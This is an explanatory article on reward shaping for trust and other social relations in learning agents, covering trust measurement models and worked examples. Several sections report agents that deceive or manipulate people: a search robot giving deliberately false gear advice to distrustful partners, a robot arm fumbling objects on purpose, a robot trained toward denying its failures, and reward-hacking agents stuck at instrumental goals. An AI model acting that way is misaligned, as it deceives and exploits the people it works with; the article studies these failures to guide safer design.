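# Reward shaping for trust and other social relations in learning agents

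## Rewards, shaping terms and trust as a measured relation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In reward shaping, the designer adds an extra term to the task reward, and the agent learns from the sum. Engineers first used such terms to speed up learning. Researchers have since used them to change how an agent treats the people and other agents around it, such as by making a robot earn its teammate's trust or making software agents cooperate.

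These purposes are in tension. A term meant only to speed up learning should leave the best behaviour unchanged, but a term meant to make a robot more considerate seems to need to change it. Being able to change the best behaviour also makes a term risky, because an agent learns to collect the reward as written, even if the designer intended something else. How much can an extra term steer an agent if it cannot change which behaviour is best?

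### States, policies and returns

A reinforcement learning problem has a set of states. Each state, s, describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what can happen next. In each state the agent takes an action, a. The environment then moves to a new state, s′, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π, and it learns by adjusting that policy to get more reward.

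More reward over time, that is, and not just at the next step. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the usual definition of the return from a given moment:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The discount keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no fixed end. It also gives the agent a mild incentive to earn rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Murphy also interprets discounting by γ as assuming that the interaction has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 plans as if it had, on average, about ten steps left.

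The value function V_π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π from there on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state, and a problem can have several optimal policies. Because the return from now equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step, the optimal values satisfy a recursive equation, the Bellman equation:

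V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · (expected V*(s′)) ]

In each state, an agent does best by picking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. This makes it easy to check whether a policy is optimal, because if no single change of action improves the sum in any state, a longer plan won't either.

### Two uses of a shaping term

Reward shaping replaces the task reward R with R + F, where the shaping term F can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Murphy presents it as a remedy for sparse rewards. If a football-playing agent receives a reward only when its team wins, it may play for a very long time before it finds any behavior worth repeating. A small extra reward for useful intermediate steps, such as touching the ball, lets it start learning earlier. But the extra reward can also change the agent's objective. In Murphy's example, the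 agent might learn to touch the ball and step away repeatedly, without ever trying to win.

In this first use, a change in the optimal policy is a defect, because the designer still judges the agent by the task reward and adds the shaping term only to help it learn. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that the added rewards guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged are those equal to the difference in some "potential" between the new state and the old.

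The second use reverses the criterion. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, observe that a robot that maximises only its task reward can lose its human partner's trust. They add a trust reward to change the robot's optimal policy, so helping it learn the old policy faster would not meet their goal. In exchange, they accept a small loss on the task.

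*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) builds the same idea into a test platform for agents that cooperate and compete at once, as firms in an alliance do. One layer of the software computes the payoffs, meaning what each party actually gets from the interaction. A separate layer turns those payoffs into the rewards from which the agents learn, and the user can switch it among private, integrated and cooperative modes. An experimenter can therefore vary the agents' aims while keeping the economic situation fixed, and see how much of the behaviour comes from the aims.

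The formula R + F is the same whether a designer adds the shaping term F to speed up learning or to give the agent a different aim. A designer who wants faster learning checks whether the agent still does the original task as well as possible, while one who wants a different aim has to name another quantity that can be measured, such as trust or joint payoff.

In a third practice, opponent shaping, one agent acts to influence how another agent *learns*, without changing either agent's reward function. The best-known early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has an agent's update account for the effect its actions will have on the other agent's next update. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried the idea on small language models that played repeated two-player games. The ordinary learner updated its policy after every 20-round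 episode. The shaper updated only after five such episodes, so its update reflected how the co-player had changed over that time. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection with an average payoff of 1 each, whereas a shaper steered its co-player towards an outcome that it could exploit. In cooperative games, the same method raised the joint payoff.

### Trust and the notions next to it

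Trust is a relational property: it holds between parties, so it depends on the other party's state or payoff as well as the agent's. Touching the ball, by contrast, involves only the agent and the ball. Fairness is also relational, since nobody can tell from one party's share alone whether a division was fair. A shaping term that rewards trust therefore has to measure something about the other party, in this case a person's mental state.

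Most robotics research on this subject takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of why people rely too much or too little on machines. Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is relevant only when the person depends on the agent for something. In Lee and See's account, it depends on the person, the agent and the context, including what the person is trying to do.

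This attitude is easy to confuse with trustworthiness, reliance and calibrated trust. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of the agent that would justify trust in it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes trust, a psychological state of the user, from trustworthiness, a set of properties of the system such as competence and reliability. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching the autopilot on or following a recommendation. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the agent is. Each of the four can be present without any of the others, and most of these separations occur in real cases.

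Lee and See use the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as their example of trust without trustworthiness. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The opposite happened in paper mills, where operators rejected capable automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

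Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) notes that people also use technology because it is convenient, because their organisation requires it, or because they have no workable alternative. Usage figures alone are therefore weak evidence of trust.

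Trust can be high without being calibrated. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes a common case, in which a user accepts a language model's fabricated statements without checking them and so trusts the model more than its reliability supports. A good system does not guarantee calibrated trust either. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), people either blindly accept or entirely reject a perfectly safe system that nobody understands. Calibrated trust also does not determine how much someone relies on a system. For example, a clerk may know that a translation tool garbles one letter in five and accordingly trust it only moderately, but still use it for every letter because the employer requires it.

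These distinctions matter for reward design because the designer usually can't directly reward what they want. The goal is probably trustworthiness, or perhaps calibrated trust, but instruments measure attitudes or behaviour. An agent that increases the attitude of trust without becoming more reliable earns the reward and makes calibration worse.

Some researchers doubt that calibrated trust, which seems the safest target, is well defined outside narrow tasks. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hiker choosing between two paths as a storm approaches. A decision tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but the hiker finds no shelter there, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the tool about distance was fully warranted, yet the decision went badly because distance was not all that mattered. Benk and Sokol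 argue that calibration presupposes a judge of correctness and a stable benchmark. An AI system may make that benchmark unstable by changing the user's beliefs, preferences or goals.

They also consider the reply that calibration just needs a better formal definition. They answer that the available definitions assume known utilities and a settled decision problem, which the hard cases lack. That answer seems right for open-ended advice, but it is much weaker for a drone that either detects a threat or misses it. Most mathematical work on trust has studied tasks of that second kind.

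### How trust becomes a number

A shaping term needs a number at every step. There are three common ways to get one.

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people do a picture-recognition test with an automated aid. In each of 40 trials, the participant chose between two pictures from memory, saw the aid's suggestion, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. The participant then rated their trust by marking a line running from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. After the last trial, participants also completed two longer questionnaires, of 12 and 8 items.

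Asking people to rate their trust after every step gives a detailed record, but it interrupts the work, and researchers must choose how to convert the answers into numbers. Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, use a seven-point scale on which the neutral answer counts as 50% and the three answers above it as 70%, 90% and 100%. Moving up one point therefore adds 20 percentage points near the middle but only 10 at the top. These uneven steps do little harm when estimating trust, but in a reward they would make the agent work harder for some kinds of client than for others.

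The second way is to watch what people do, typically by counting how often a person accepts the agent's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tested whether people relied on advice when they should. The best of these measures require knowing whether each piece of advice was correct, since accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Most of the experiments also recorded the person's own answer before showing the advice, because agreement is weak evidence of reliance if the person would have given the same answer anyway. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate. Benk and Sokol add that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two are different concepts.

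Inferring trust from behaviour also requires a model of how trust affects behaviour. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, compare two such models. In the disuse model, a person with little trust ignores the robot and follows their own judgement. In the reverse psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Suppose a person whose trust is 0.3 follows the robot with probability 0.3, and their own judgement would match the robot's half the time. The disuse model then predicts agreement in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of cases, and the reverse psychology model in 30%. An observer who measured trust by counting agreements would therefore report two very different levels for the same underlying trust.

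The third way is to compute trust from the agent's record. The model that recurs in this literature comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It treats trust as a quantity between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a standard probability distribution on that interval with two positive parameters, α and β. The first accumulates good experience with the agent and the second bad experience. Expected trust is

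α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. For example, a client might start at (α, β) = (2, 2), with expected trust of 2/4 = 0.50. If w_s = 1 and w_f = 2, a success moves the parameters to (3, 2) and raises trust to 3/5 = 0.60. A failure moves them to (2, 4) and lowers trust to 2/6 ≈ 0.33. The gain is 0.10 and the loss is about 0.17, so after one failure the client needs two successes in a row to return to 0.50.

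Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three regularities found in earlier experiments. Yang and colleagues call these continuity, negativity bias and stabilization.

*Continuity* means that trust now depends on trust a moment ago. The model has this property because every update starts from the previous α and β.

*Negativity bias* means that failures change trust more than successes do. Yang and colleagues found it again in their recognition test. They also describe an older experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. The Beta model produces the bias by setting w_f larger than w_s, and Pant and Yu's simulated partners have a similar bias, of three to one. But the Beta model does not produce the bias when trust is already very low, because trust then has little room to fall. For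 a client at (1, 5), for example, a success raises trust from 0.17 to 0.29, while a failure lowers it only to 0.13.

*Stabilization* means that each new outcome changes trust less as experience with the same agent grows. A client at (20, 20) has the same expected trust as one at (2, 2), but a success raises it only to 0.51 and a failure lowers it only to 0.48.

The model also gives the level at which trust settles. If the agent succeeds with probability r, then after many interactions trust approaches

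r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

With w_s = 1 and w_f = 2, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has long-run trust of 0.82, and one that succeeds 70% of the time has 0.54. Long-run trust equals r only when the two weights are equal. If the scale is read as a probability of success, a client with a negativity bias therefore never becomes calibrated, however long the relationship lasts. A rise in that client's trust may move it closer to the agent's true reliability or past it, and one cannot tell which from the trust number.

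Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 participants, who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. The drones' threat detection was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The researchers fitted the model to each person using data from the other 38, that person's first ten trust reports, and one further report every ten trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models that the researchers had adapted to use the same performance data. For most participants, the fitted w_f was larger than w_s.

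The model fit some participants poorly, which the average does not show. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" behaved as the model predicts, "oscillators" reported trust that swung from trial to trial, and "disbelievers" reported very little trust throughout, whatever the drones did. The model also assumes that the agent's ability stays constant and that the person sees at once whether a task succeeded. The experiment took about an hour, which is a short time to study how trust develops. Dagdanov and colleagues later relaxed one of these assumptions by updating the estimate at every step within a task instead of waiting for the result at the end.

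*A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, by Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad, starts from another formula, in which trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest experience. If the fraction is 0.2 and trust stands at 0.5, a perfect experience raises it to 0.6 and a terrible one lowers it to 0.4. The hundredth experience counts as much as the first, so this rule on its own produces neither negativity bias nor stabilization. In an early version of the model, people's own trust ratings did not predict the model's score. A refined version that also accounts for risk and people's dislike of ambiguity did better in a study with four sessions of human-robot play.

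A modelled trust score summarises the agent's record rather than measuring the person's own trust. The Beta model takes only successes and failures as inputs, so an apology or a flattering remark does not change the score, though it might change a questionnaire answer. The trust people report also depends on more than the agent's performance. In the recognition test, Yang and colleagues found that a failure by the aid lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and a success raised it more when the participant had answered wrongly without help, although the aid's reliability was the same in each case.

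The Beta model is also convenient for reward design because the pair (α, β) contains everything in the history that matters for how trust will change next. The pair can therefore go into the state, alongside variables like the robot's position or the time of day, and a shaping term can depend on it.

### A two-state adviser

In the smallest useful example, an adviser serves one client, whose trust is either low or high, and the discount factor is 0.9. When trust is low, the adviser can only repair the relationship, which earns no reward and makes trust high again. When trust is high, the adviser has a choice that differs between two versions of the problem.

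| Version | Trust now | Action | Task reward | Trust next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | low | repair | 0 | high |
| A | high | serve | 1 | high |
| A | high | lapse | 0 | low |
| B | high | agree | 1 | high |
| B | high | be candid | 4 | low |

In version A, the adviser can do the job or neglect it. In version B, the adviser can tell the client what the client wants to hear, or say something unwelcome that is worth four times as much to the task but lowers the client's trust.

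Start from high trust in version A. An adviser who always serves earns 1 at every step, so the return is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

An adviser who lapses whenever trust is high alternates between lapsing and repairing. Both earn 0, so the return is 0. Even a single lapse lowers the return by 1.9, from 10 to 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, because the adviser earns nothing for two steps before resuming steady service.

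In version B, an adviser who always agrees also earns 1 at every step, for a return of 10. One who is candid whenever trust is high earns 4, then 0 for the repair, then 4 again, and so on:

4 + 0 + 0.9² × 4 + 0 + 0.9⁴ × 4 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.81) = 4 / 0.19 = 21.05.

Candour is optimal by the Bellman equation. If the adviser agrees once and then goes back to being candid, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 21.05 = 19.95, which is less than the 21.05 from staying candid.

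The versions differ only in the reward for the action that loses trust. Losing trust delays all later rewards by two steps, which reduces an adviser's return of 10 by exactly 1.9. The lapse in version A earns 0, well below 1.9, so the task reward already favours the policy that keeps the client's trust high, and a shaping term for trust could at most help the adviser find that policy sooner. Candour in version B earns 4, well above 1.9, and the best policy for the task leaves trust low half the time. A shaping term could keep trust high throughout only by changing which policy is optimal, which would reduce the task return by 11.05 and produce an adviser who always agrees with the client.

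## The argument for putting a relational term in the reward

In version B of the adviser problem, the policy that earns the most for the task leaves the client distrustful half the time. A designer who wants to add a reward for trust in such a case is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. An agent can raise its task reward while it damages a relation with someone.
2. The relation matters beyond what the task reward records.
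3. The designer can measure the relation well enough.
4. Agents learn to do what designers reward.

If all four premises hold, the designer should reward the relation. Good evidence supports the first. The argument depends mostly on the second, which experiments alone can't settle because it is partly a claim about what is valuable.

### A robot that profits from distrust

The clearest example of the first premise is the set of 2021 simulations in which Guo and colleagues compared the disuse and reverse psychology models of a distrustful person. A person and a robot search 15 sites in a town for threats. At each site, the robot goes in first, scans, and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which is heavy and takes time to put on. The task reward is a weighted penalty for injury and lost time. In the simulations, the penalty at a site with a threat is 110 without the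 gear and 61 with it. At a site without a threat, the penalty is 6 without the gear and 50 with it.

Suppose the robot is almost certain that a site holds a threat, and the person's trust is 1/3. Under the reverse psychology model, the person follows the advice with probability 1/3 and otherwise does the opposite. If the robot honestly recommends the gear, the expected cost is 1/3 × 61 + 2/3 × 110 = 93.7. If it advises against the gear, the person will probably put it on, and the expected cost falls to 2/3 × 61 + 1/3 × 110 = 77.3. When the threat appears, the false advice lowers trust further, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite of what the robot advises. At a trust of 0.1, the same advice brings the expected cost down to 65.9.

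In the simulation, the optimal policy is for the robot to advise honestly when trust is high and give the opposite advice when trust is low. The switch comes slightly above the neutral level because a failure adds twice as much bad experience as a success adds good experience, which makes distrust quicker to reach. Under the disuse model, where nobody does the opposite of what the robot advises, the robot gains nothing from false advice and the optimal policy is honest.

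To correct the false advice, Guo and colleagues changed the reward at site k from R to

R + λ(k) · 1[trust rises]

The last factor equals 1 if the robot's action raises trust and 0 if it doesn't. This makes the shaping term a gain bonus, with no penalty when trust falls. The weight was λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)), which is about 30 at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the fifteenth, so the robot should build trust early and concentrate on the mission later. With the bonus, the robot advised honestly in most states, although it gave false advice again at the last site.

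Guo and colleagues then simulated whole missions, 10,000 times for each combination of settings. With an initial trust of 0.33 and accurate sensors on the robot, the averages were as follows (mission rewards are negative because they are costs):

| Model the robot assumes | How the person behaves | Mission reward, without → with bonus | Final trust, without → with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
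| reverse psychology | reverse psychology | −768 → −833 | 0.22 → 0.35 |
| reverse psychology | disuse | −809 → −763 | 0.22 → 0.35 |
| disuse | disuse | −711 → −713 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| disuse | reverse psychology | −878 → −877 | 0.48 → 0.48 |

When the robot correctly expected the person to do the opposite of what it advised, the bonus lowered the team's score by 65 points and left trust about where it began. When the robot wrongly expected this, the bonus raised the score by 46 points, because it stopped the robot from giving false advice to someone who would not do the opposite. With an initial trust of 0.67, the bonus made little difference. When robot and person both fitted the reverse psychology model, the mission reward went from −798 to −801 and final trust from 0.60 to 0.63.

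The lower half of the table makes this result harder to use in defense of trust rewards. A robot that assumed disuse and had no bonus ended with more trust than the robot with the bonus. Changing the robot's model of the person raised trust more than changing its reward did. But this avoids a loss of mission reward only if the model is accurate. If people actually invert the advice, the robot that assumes disuse has the lowest mission reward in the table.

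All of this work was done in simulation. Because the Beta model responds only to successes and failures, the "trust" bonus is in effect a bonus for correct advice. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, later gave a similar fading bonus to a simulated drone that advised 45 real people at 100 sites each. They did not run a version without the bonus, so we can't tell from the experiment what the bonus achieved.

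Better evidence from real people comes from driving. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) had 30 people drive in a simulator while a robot car tried to merge into their lane. Each participant faced three controllers, for 20 merges each. One controller kept drivers uncertain about whether it would yield, so that they would hold back and let it in. It was good at merging, but drivers gave it a median trust rating of 2 out of 7. A second controller was predictable and accommodating. Its median rating was 5, but drivers learned to exploit it and blocked it more as the merges went on.

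This conflict may be hard to remove by design. In a separate test with simulated drivers, Mun and colleagues tried a car that was assertive but predictable, and the drivers gave way to it no more than to the accommodating one. The influence came from the unpredictability, which people also disliked. The simulated drivers were programmed to be cautious under uncertainty, so the test is weaker evidence than the human study. Still, the first premise looks true: a robot can do its job better in ways that make people trust it less.

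### Predicting trust without rewarding it

The main objection is that none of this requires adding a relational term to the reward. If distrust hurts task performance, an agent that can predict trust will maintain it anyway, because trust is part of the state and affects later task rewards.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner of this kind. A robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As it reaches for each object, the person can let it proceed or step in and take the object themselves. The planner treats trust as a hidden part of the state, which it infers from a model of how people respond to success and failure. Its reward covers only the table:

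| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people online and then compared the trust-aware planner with one that ignored trust. The robot never failed in these experiments. The planner that ignored trust went for the glass, the most valuable object, first, and people stopped it. The trust-aware planner began with the bottles, which people let it take even when they had little trust in it, and left the glass until last.

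Among 201 online participants, people who worked with the trust-aware planner stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Among 20 people who worked with a real robot arm, interventions fell to zero for the can and by 71% for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware planner earned significantly more in both experiments, although average trust did not differ significantly between the two planners. The gain came largely from timing, because the robot relied least on people's trust when they had the least reason to trust it.

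So a robot can learn to build trust without a trust term in its reward, but the same planner can also learn to destroy trust. Chen and colleagues next supposed that the robot would drop the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try is then worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the robot does better if the person steps in. They also cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. Under the resulting policy, the robot reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person doesn't step in, the robot infers that trust is high, deliberately fumbles the bottles, and only then goes for the glass.

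Fumbling three bottles loses at most 0.9 in reward, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, it would have to make them 38 points more likely. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the fumbling policy averaged −1.36, against −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. Maximising trust therefore did not maximise performance in the learned model, but no one cleared a table with the robot that fumbled on purpose. The comparison was also with a policy that maximised trust alone, so it does not show how well a modest trust term added to the task reward would work.

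In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), a robot and a human participant jointly balanced an inverted pendulum, and the robot also received a reward for getting the person involved. A robot that modelled the person as trusting sometimes unbalanced the pendulum to convince them to take over.

In the bottles-first strategy, the deliberate fumbling and the false advice about protective gear, the agent plans the same way, predicting how its actions will change someone's trust and choosing those it expects to earn the most reward. Better prediction helps the person when the task benefits from their trust, but works against them when it benefits from their distrust.

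### What the task reward leaves out

The objection from prediction succeeds completely if the task reward contains everything that matters. The second premise is that it does not, and there are at least two good reasons to believe this in some cases.

One reason to add a relational term is that the task reward may stop before the effects of trust do. The search robot's return ends at site 15, so the person's trust after that site doesn't affect it. If the person has to work with another robot the next day, damaged trust could harm that work without lowering the search robot's return. A designer could extend the horizon to cover the later work or assign a value to the final level of trust. The second option already puts a relational term in the reward.

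The other reason for a relational term is that the person has interests of their own. Drivers in Mun and colleagues' study rated their comfort at a median of 2 with the unpredictable car and 5 with the accommodating one. Their unease did not reduce the car's reward, so a better model of the drivers would only have helped the car exploit them. Social dilemmas show the same conflict more clearly, since each agent can gain by taking advantage of the others.

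But these reasons support a concern for the person, and high trust is a poor proxy for that concern. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models trust between the users and developers of AI systems as a decision to check less often. Suppose a developer earns 4 per round when a user adopts its system, safety costs 1, the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.5, and the relationship lasts 10 rounds. If the user never checks, a safe system earns the developer 3 per round and an unsafe one earns 3.5. If the user checks every round and leaves after the first unsafe round, a safe system still earns 3 per round, but an unsafe one earns 3.5 once and then nothing, an average of 0.35 per round.

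But checking takes effort, so once every developer is safe, users who stop checking do slightly better than those who continue. As users stop, unsafe systems become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues find that safe and widely used systems last only when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to still do it occasionally. Under those conditions, raising trust to the maximum would hurt the users who trust.

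*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports that trust was highest and performance worst in the simulated scenario with an unreliable robot. Productivity was highest in the scenario with the lowest trust.

Calibrated trust is a more plausible thing to value, but a single trust number can mislead here as well. When Chen and colleagues' robot fumbles bottles it could have handled, it brings the person's general trust closer to the level the robot deserves with the glass. This better protects the person, but it also gives them a false belief about the robot's ability to handle bottles. Whether that improves the relation depends on whether the designer cares about good outcomes for the person or about honesty towards them, and a single trust score doesn't capture that difference.

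### Measuring well enough for what?

Trust can be estimated from behaviour well enough for some purposes. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) inferred trust from how people used a delivery robot, and the estimates corresponded to the trust people reported. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026), a model used people's behaviour to predict which robot movements they would prefer during a shared chemistry task. The robot could then adjust its speed and its distance from the person without asking.

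A gain bonus requires precise estimates because it depends on *changes* in trust, which are usually much smaller than its level. Bhat and colleagues predicted their participants' trust with a typical error of 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the Beta model's client at (20, 20), a success adds only 0.012, about a tenth of that error. Part of the error is probably a steady bias, which would cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the next, but the rest would obscure the change. Oscillators, the participants whose trust swings rapidly, were the hardest to predict, so an agent that learns from these estimates would get its noisiest feedback from them.

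Behavioural measures raise another problem. Bashir and colleagues' definition is attractive for research because anyone can observe whether a user checks, but if it were used as a reward, an agent would score higher for being watched less.

The fourth premise also weakens the argument. Agents do learn what designers reward, but the easiest way to raise a measured relation may be one that nobody wanted. In the delivery study, a long explanation best repaired trust that was already low, but denial best prevented a loss of trust when the robot failed. A robot trained to raise the trust estimate would therefore be rewarded for denying its failures, even though the estimate was accurate.

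### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Even if trust could be measured perfectly, rewarding it could still cause problems, because trust is often a means to something else. For example, people let a robot take the glass when they trust it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a reward that treats a means as an end, even slightly, can lead to very bad outcomes.

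The example has three states. In the common state the agent earns 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 per step. It can stay there for any number of steps or move to the terminal goal, which is worth M. After reaching the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

Take ε = 0.01 and M = 100. An agent that always moves on spends most of its time waiting in the common state, but its average reward per step is

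ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.99 / 1.02 = 0.97

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 2, one fiftieth of the real prize, at the instrumental goal to encourage progress. Each step there then earns 1 instead of −1 under the new reward. An agent that keeps moving averages (0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 100) / 1.02 = 0.99 on the new reward, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages 1. The best policy under the new reward is therefore to get there and never leave. Under the true reward, staying there earns −1 per step, the lowest average that any policy can have.

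The extended version of the paper gives the exact condition. The agent gets stuck if the instrumental goal seems to earn more than the common state and also more than

(r₁ + ε·r₃) / (1 + ε)

where r₁ and r₃ are the apparent rewards in the common state and at the terminal goal. Here the threshold is 1/1.01, or 0.99. It shrinks as ε does, so the rarer the real prize, the smaller the bonus that can distract the agent from it.

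Marklund and colleagues trace the failure to environments where states with high reward are hard to revisit, while some valuable but unrewarding states are easy to revisit. Trust fits this description well in many jobs. A doctor may need a patient's full trust twice a year, for a decision the patient would rather avoid, and could spend every other appointment being agreeable. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that learns to have patients repeatedly resist a compulsion for a minute, because a cured patient would stop coming. They also describe an Atari agent, from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, that learned its reward from human feedback. It climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

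The reward learned in the Atari study favoured ladders, though nobody intended it to. People who compare two short clips of behaviour judge them partly by what seems likely to happen next, but the usual way of learning a reward from their choices treats the whole judgement as a response to what the clips show. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people compare single steps in this way, the learned reward leaves the agent in their example stuck for any M above about 1.01 when ε = 0.01. A trust reward learned from people's choices could contain the same error.

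The theorems about getting stuck cover only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general result to future work. The objection also assumes that trust is *only* a means, so whether it applies depends on the second premise. If trust matters only because it helps the task, the agent can learn to predict it, and a separate reward is unnecessary and possibly harmful. If the relation matters in itself, rewarding it doesn't mistake a means for an end, but the designer still has to decide how much task performance to give up for it.

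### Constraints and other ways to set the balance

Choosing that exchange rate by hand is hard. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a navigation task with up to three side requirements, such as staying out of lava. Testing every combination of seven candidate weights per requirement takes 7 trials for one requirement and 343 for three. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead states a threshold, such as "trust is high in at least three steps out of four". The Lagrangian method, a common algorithm, then raises the penalty weight while the agent violates the constraint and lowers it once the agent complies. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) builds whole robot tasks out of constraints, so no one has to tune the weights by hand.

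A constraint can also express some goals that a simple bonus can't. In version B of the adviser problem, always agreeing earns a long-run average of 1 per step and keeps trust high all the time. Being candid whenever trust is high earns an average of 2 and keeps trust high half the time. Repeatedly agreeing twice, being candid once and then repairing the relationship earns an average of (1 + 1 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 1.5 and keeps trust high three quarters of the time.

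The constraint above selects this mixed policy. A fixed bonus b for each step with high trust never makes it the single best choice. With the bonus, always agreeing earns 1 + b, always being candid earns 2 + b/2, and the mixed policy earns 1.5 + 0.75b, which is always halfway between the other two. The adviser should therefore always be candid when b is below 2 and always agree when b is above 2. At exactly 2, all three policies tie. A designer who tuned b by hand would see the adviser switch from always being candid to always agreeing, and might conclude that no compromise existed. Multi-objective methods avoid that mistake by keeping the task return and the trust return separate, so that the designer can see all three options before choosing.

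Mun and colleagues built a planner that all but excluded any manoeuvre that endangered safety or the merge, and balanced influence against trust among those that remained. The third controller in their study switched between the two aims. It pursued influence when fewer than 60% of recent merges had succeeded or the driver seemed to expect it to yield, then went back to building trust. It did as well against drivers as the pure influence controller, with a modestly higher median trust of 3 instead of 2.

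A designer can also leave trust out of the reward and improve the task reward instead, since people sometimes distrust a robot because they correctly judge that it is pursuing a different goal from theirs. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) compared three robots that differed in how they used their partner's priorities. People placed the most trust in the robot that adopted those priorities as its own, and they agreed with its recommendations significantly more often.

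### When the argument holds

The case for a relational reward is strongest when the agent's return doesn't include the harm, and wouldn't include it even with a longer horizon or a better model of the person. The merging car meets this condition because it gains from the driver's unease. A trust bonus would have added little to what the planner already did for the table-clearing robot with reliable hands, which doesn't meet the condition.

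The measured quantity also has to rise for the reasons the designer cares about. It does in the search mission, where only correct advice raises the simulated person's trust. A score that an agent can protect through denial doesn't meet this requirement, no matter how closely it tracks what people report.

Finally, the agent must not be able to earn reward from the relation while neglecting the relation's purpose. A threshold helps, because an agent that has reached it gains nothing by pushing trust higher. A fading weight like λ(k) helps in a mission with a known end, but a robot may work with the same people for years, so the fading can't be timed to a last site. In their 2023 follow-up, Guo and colleagues replaced the fading bonus with a potential-based one to limit how much pursuing trust could harm task performance.

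## Social reward terms that change what agents aim at

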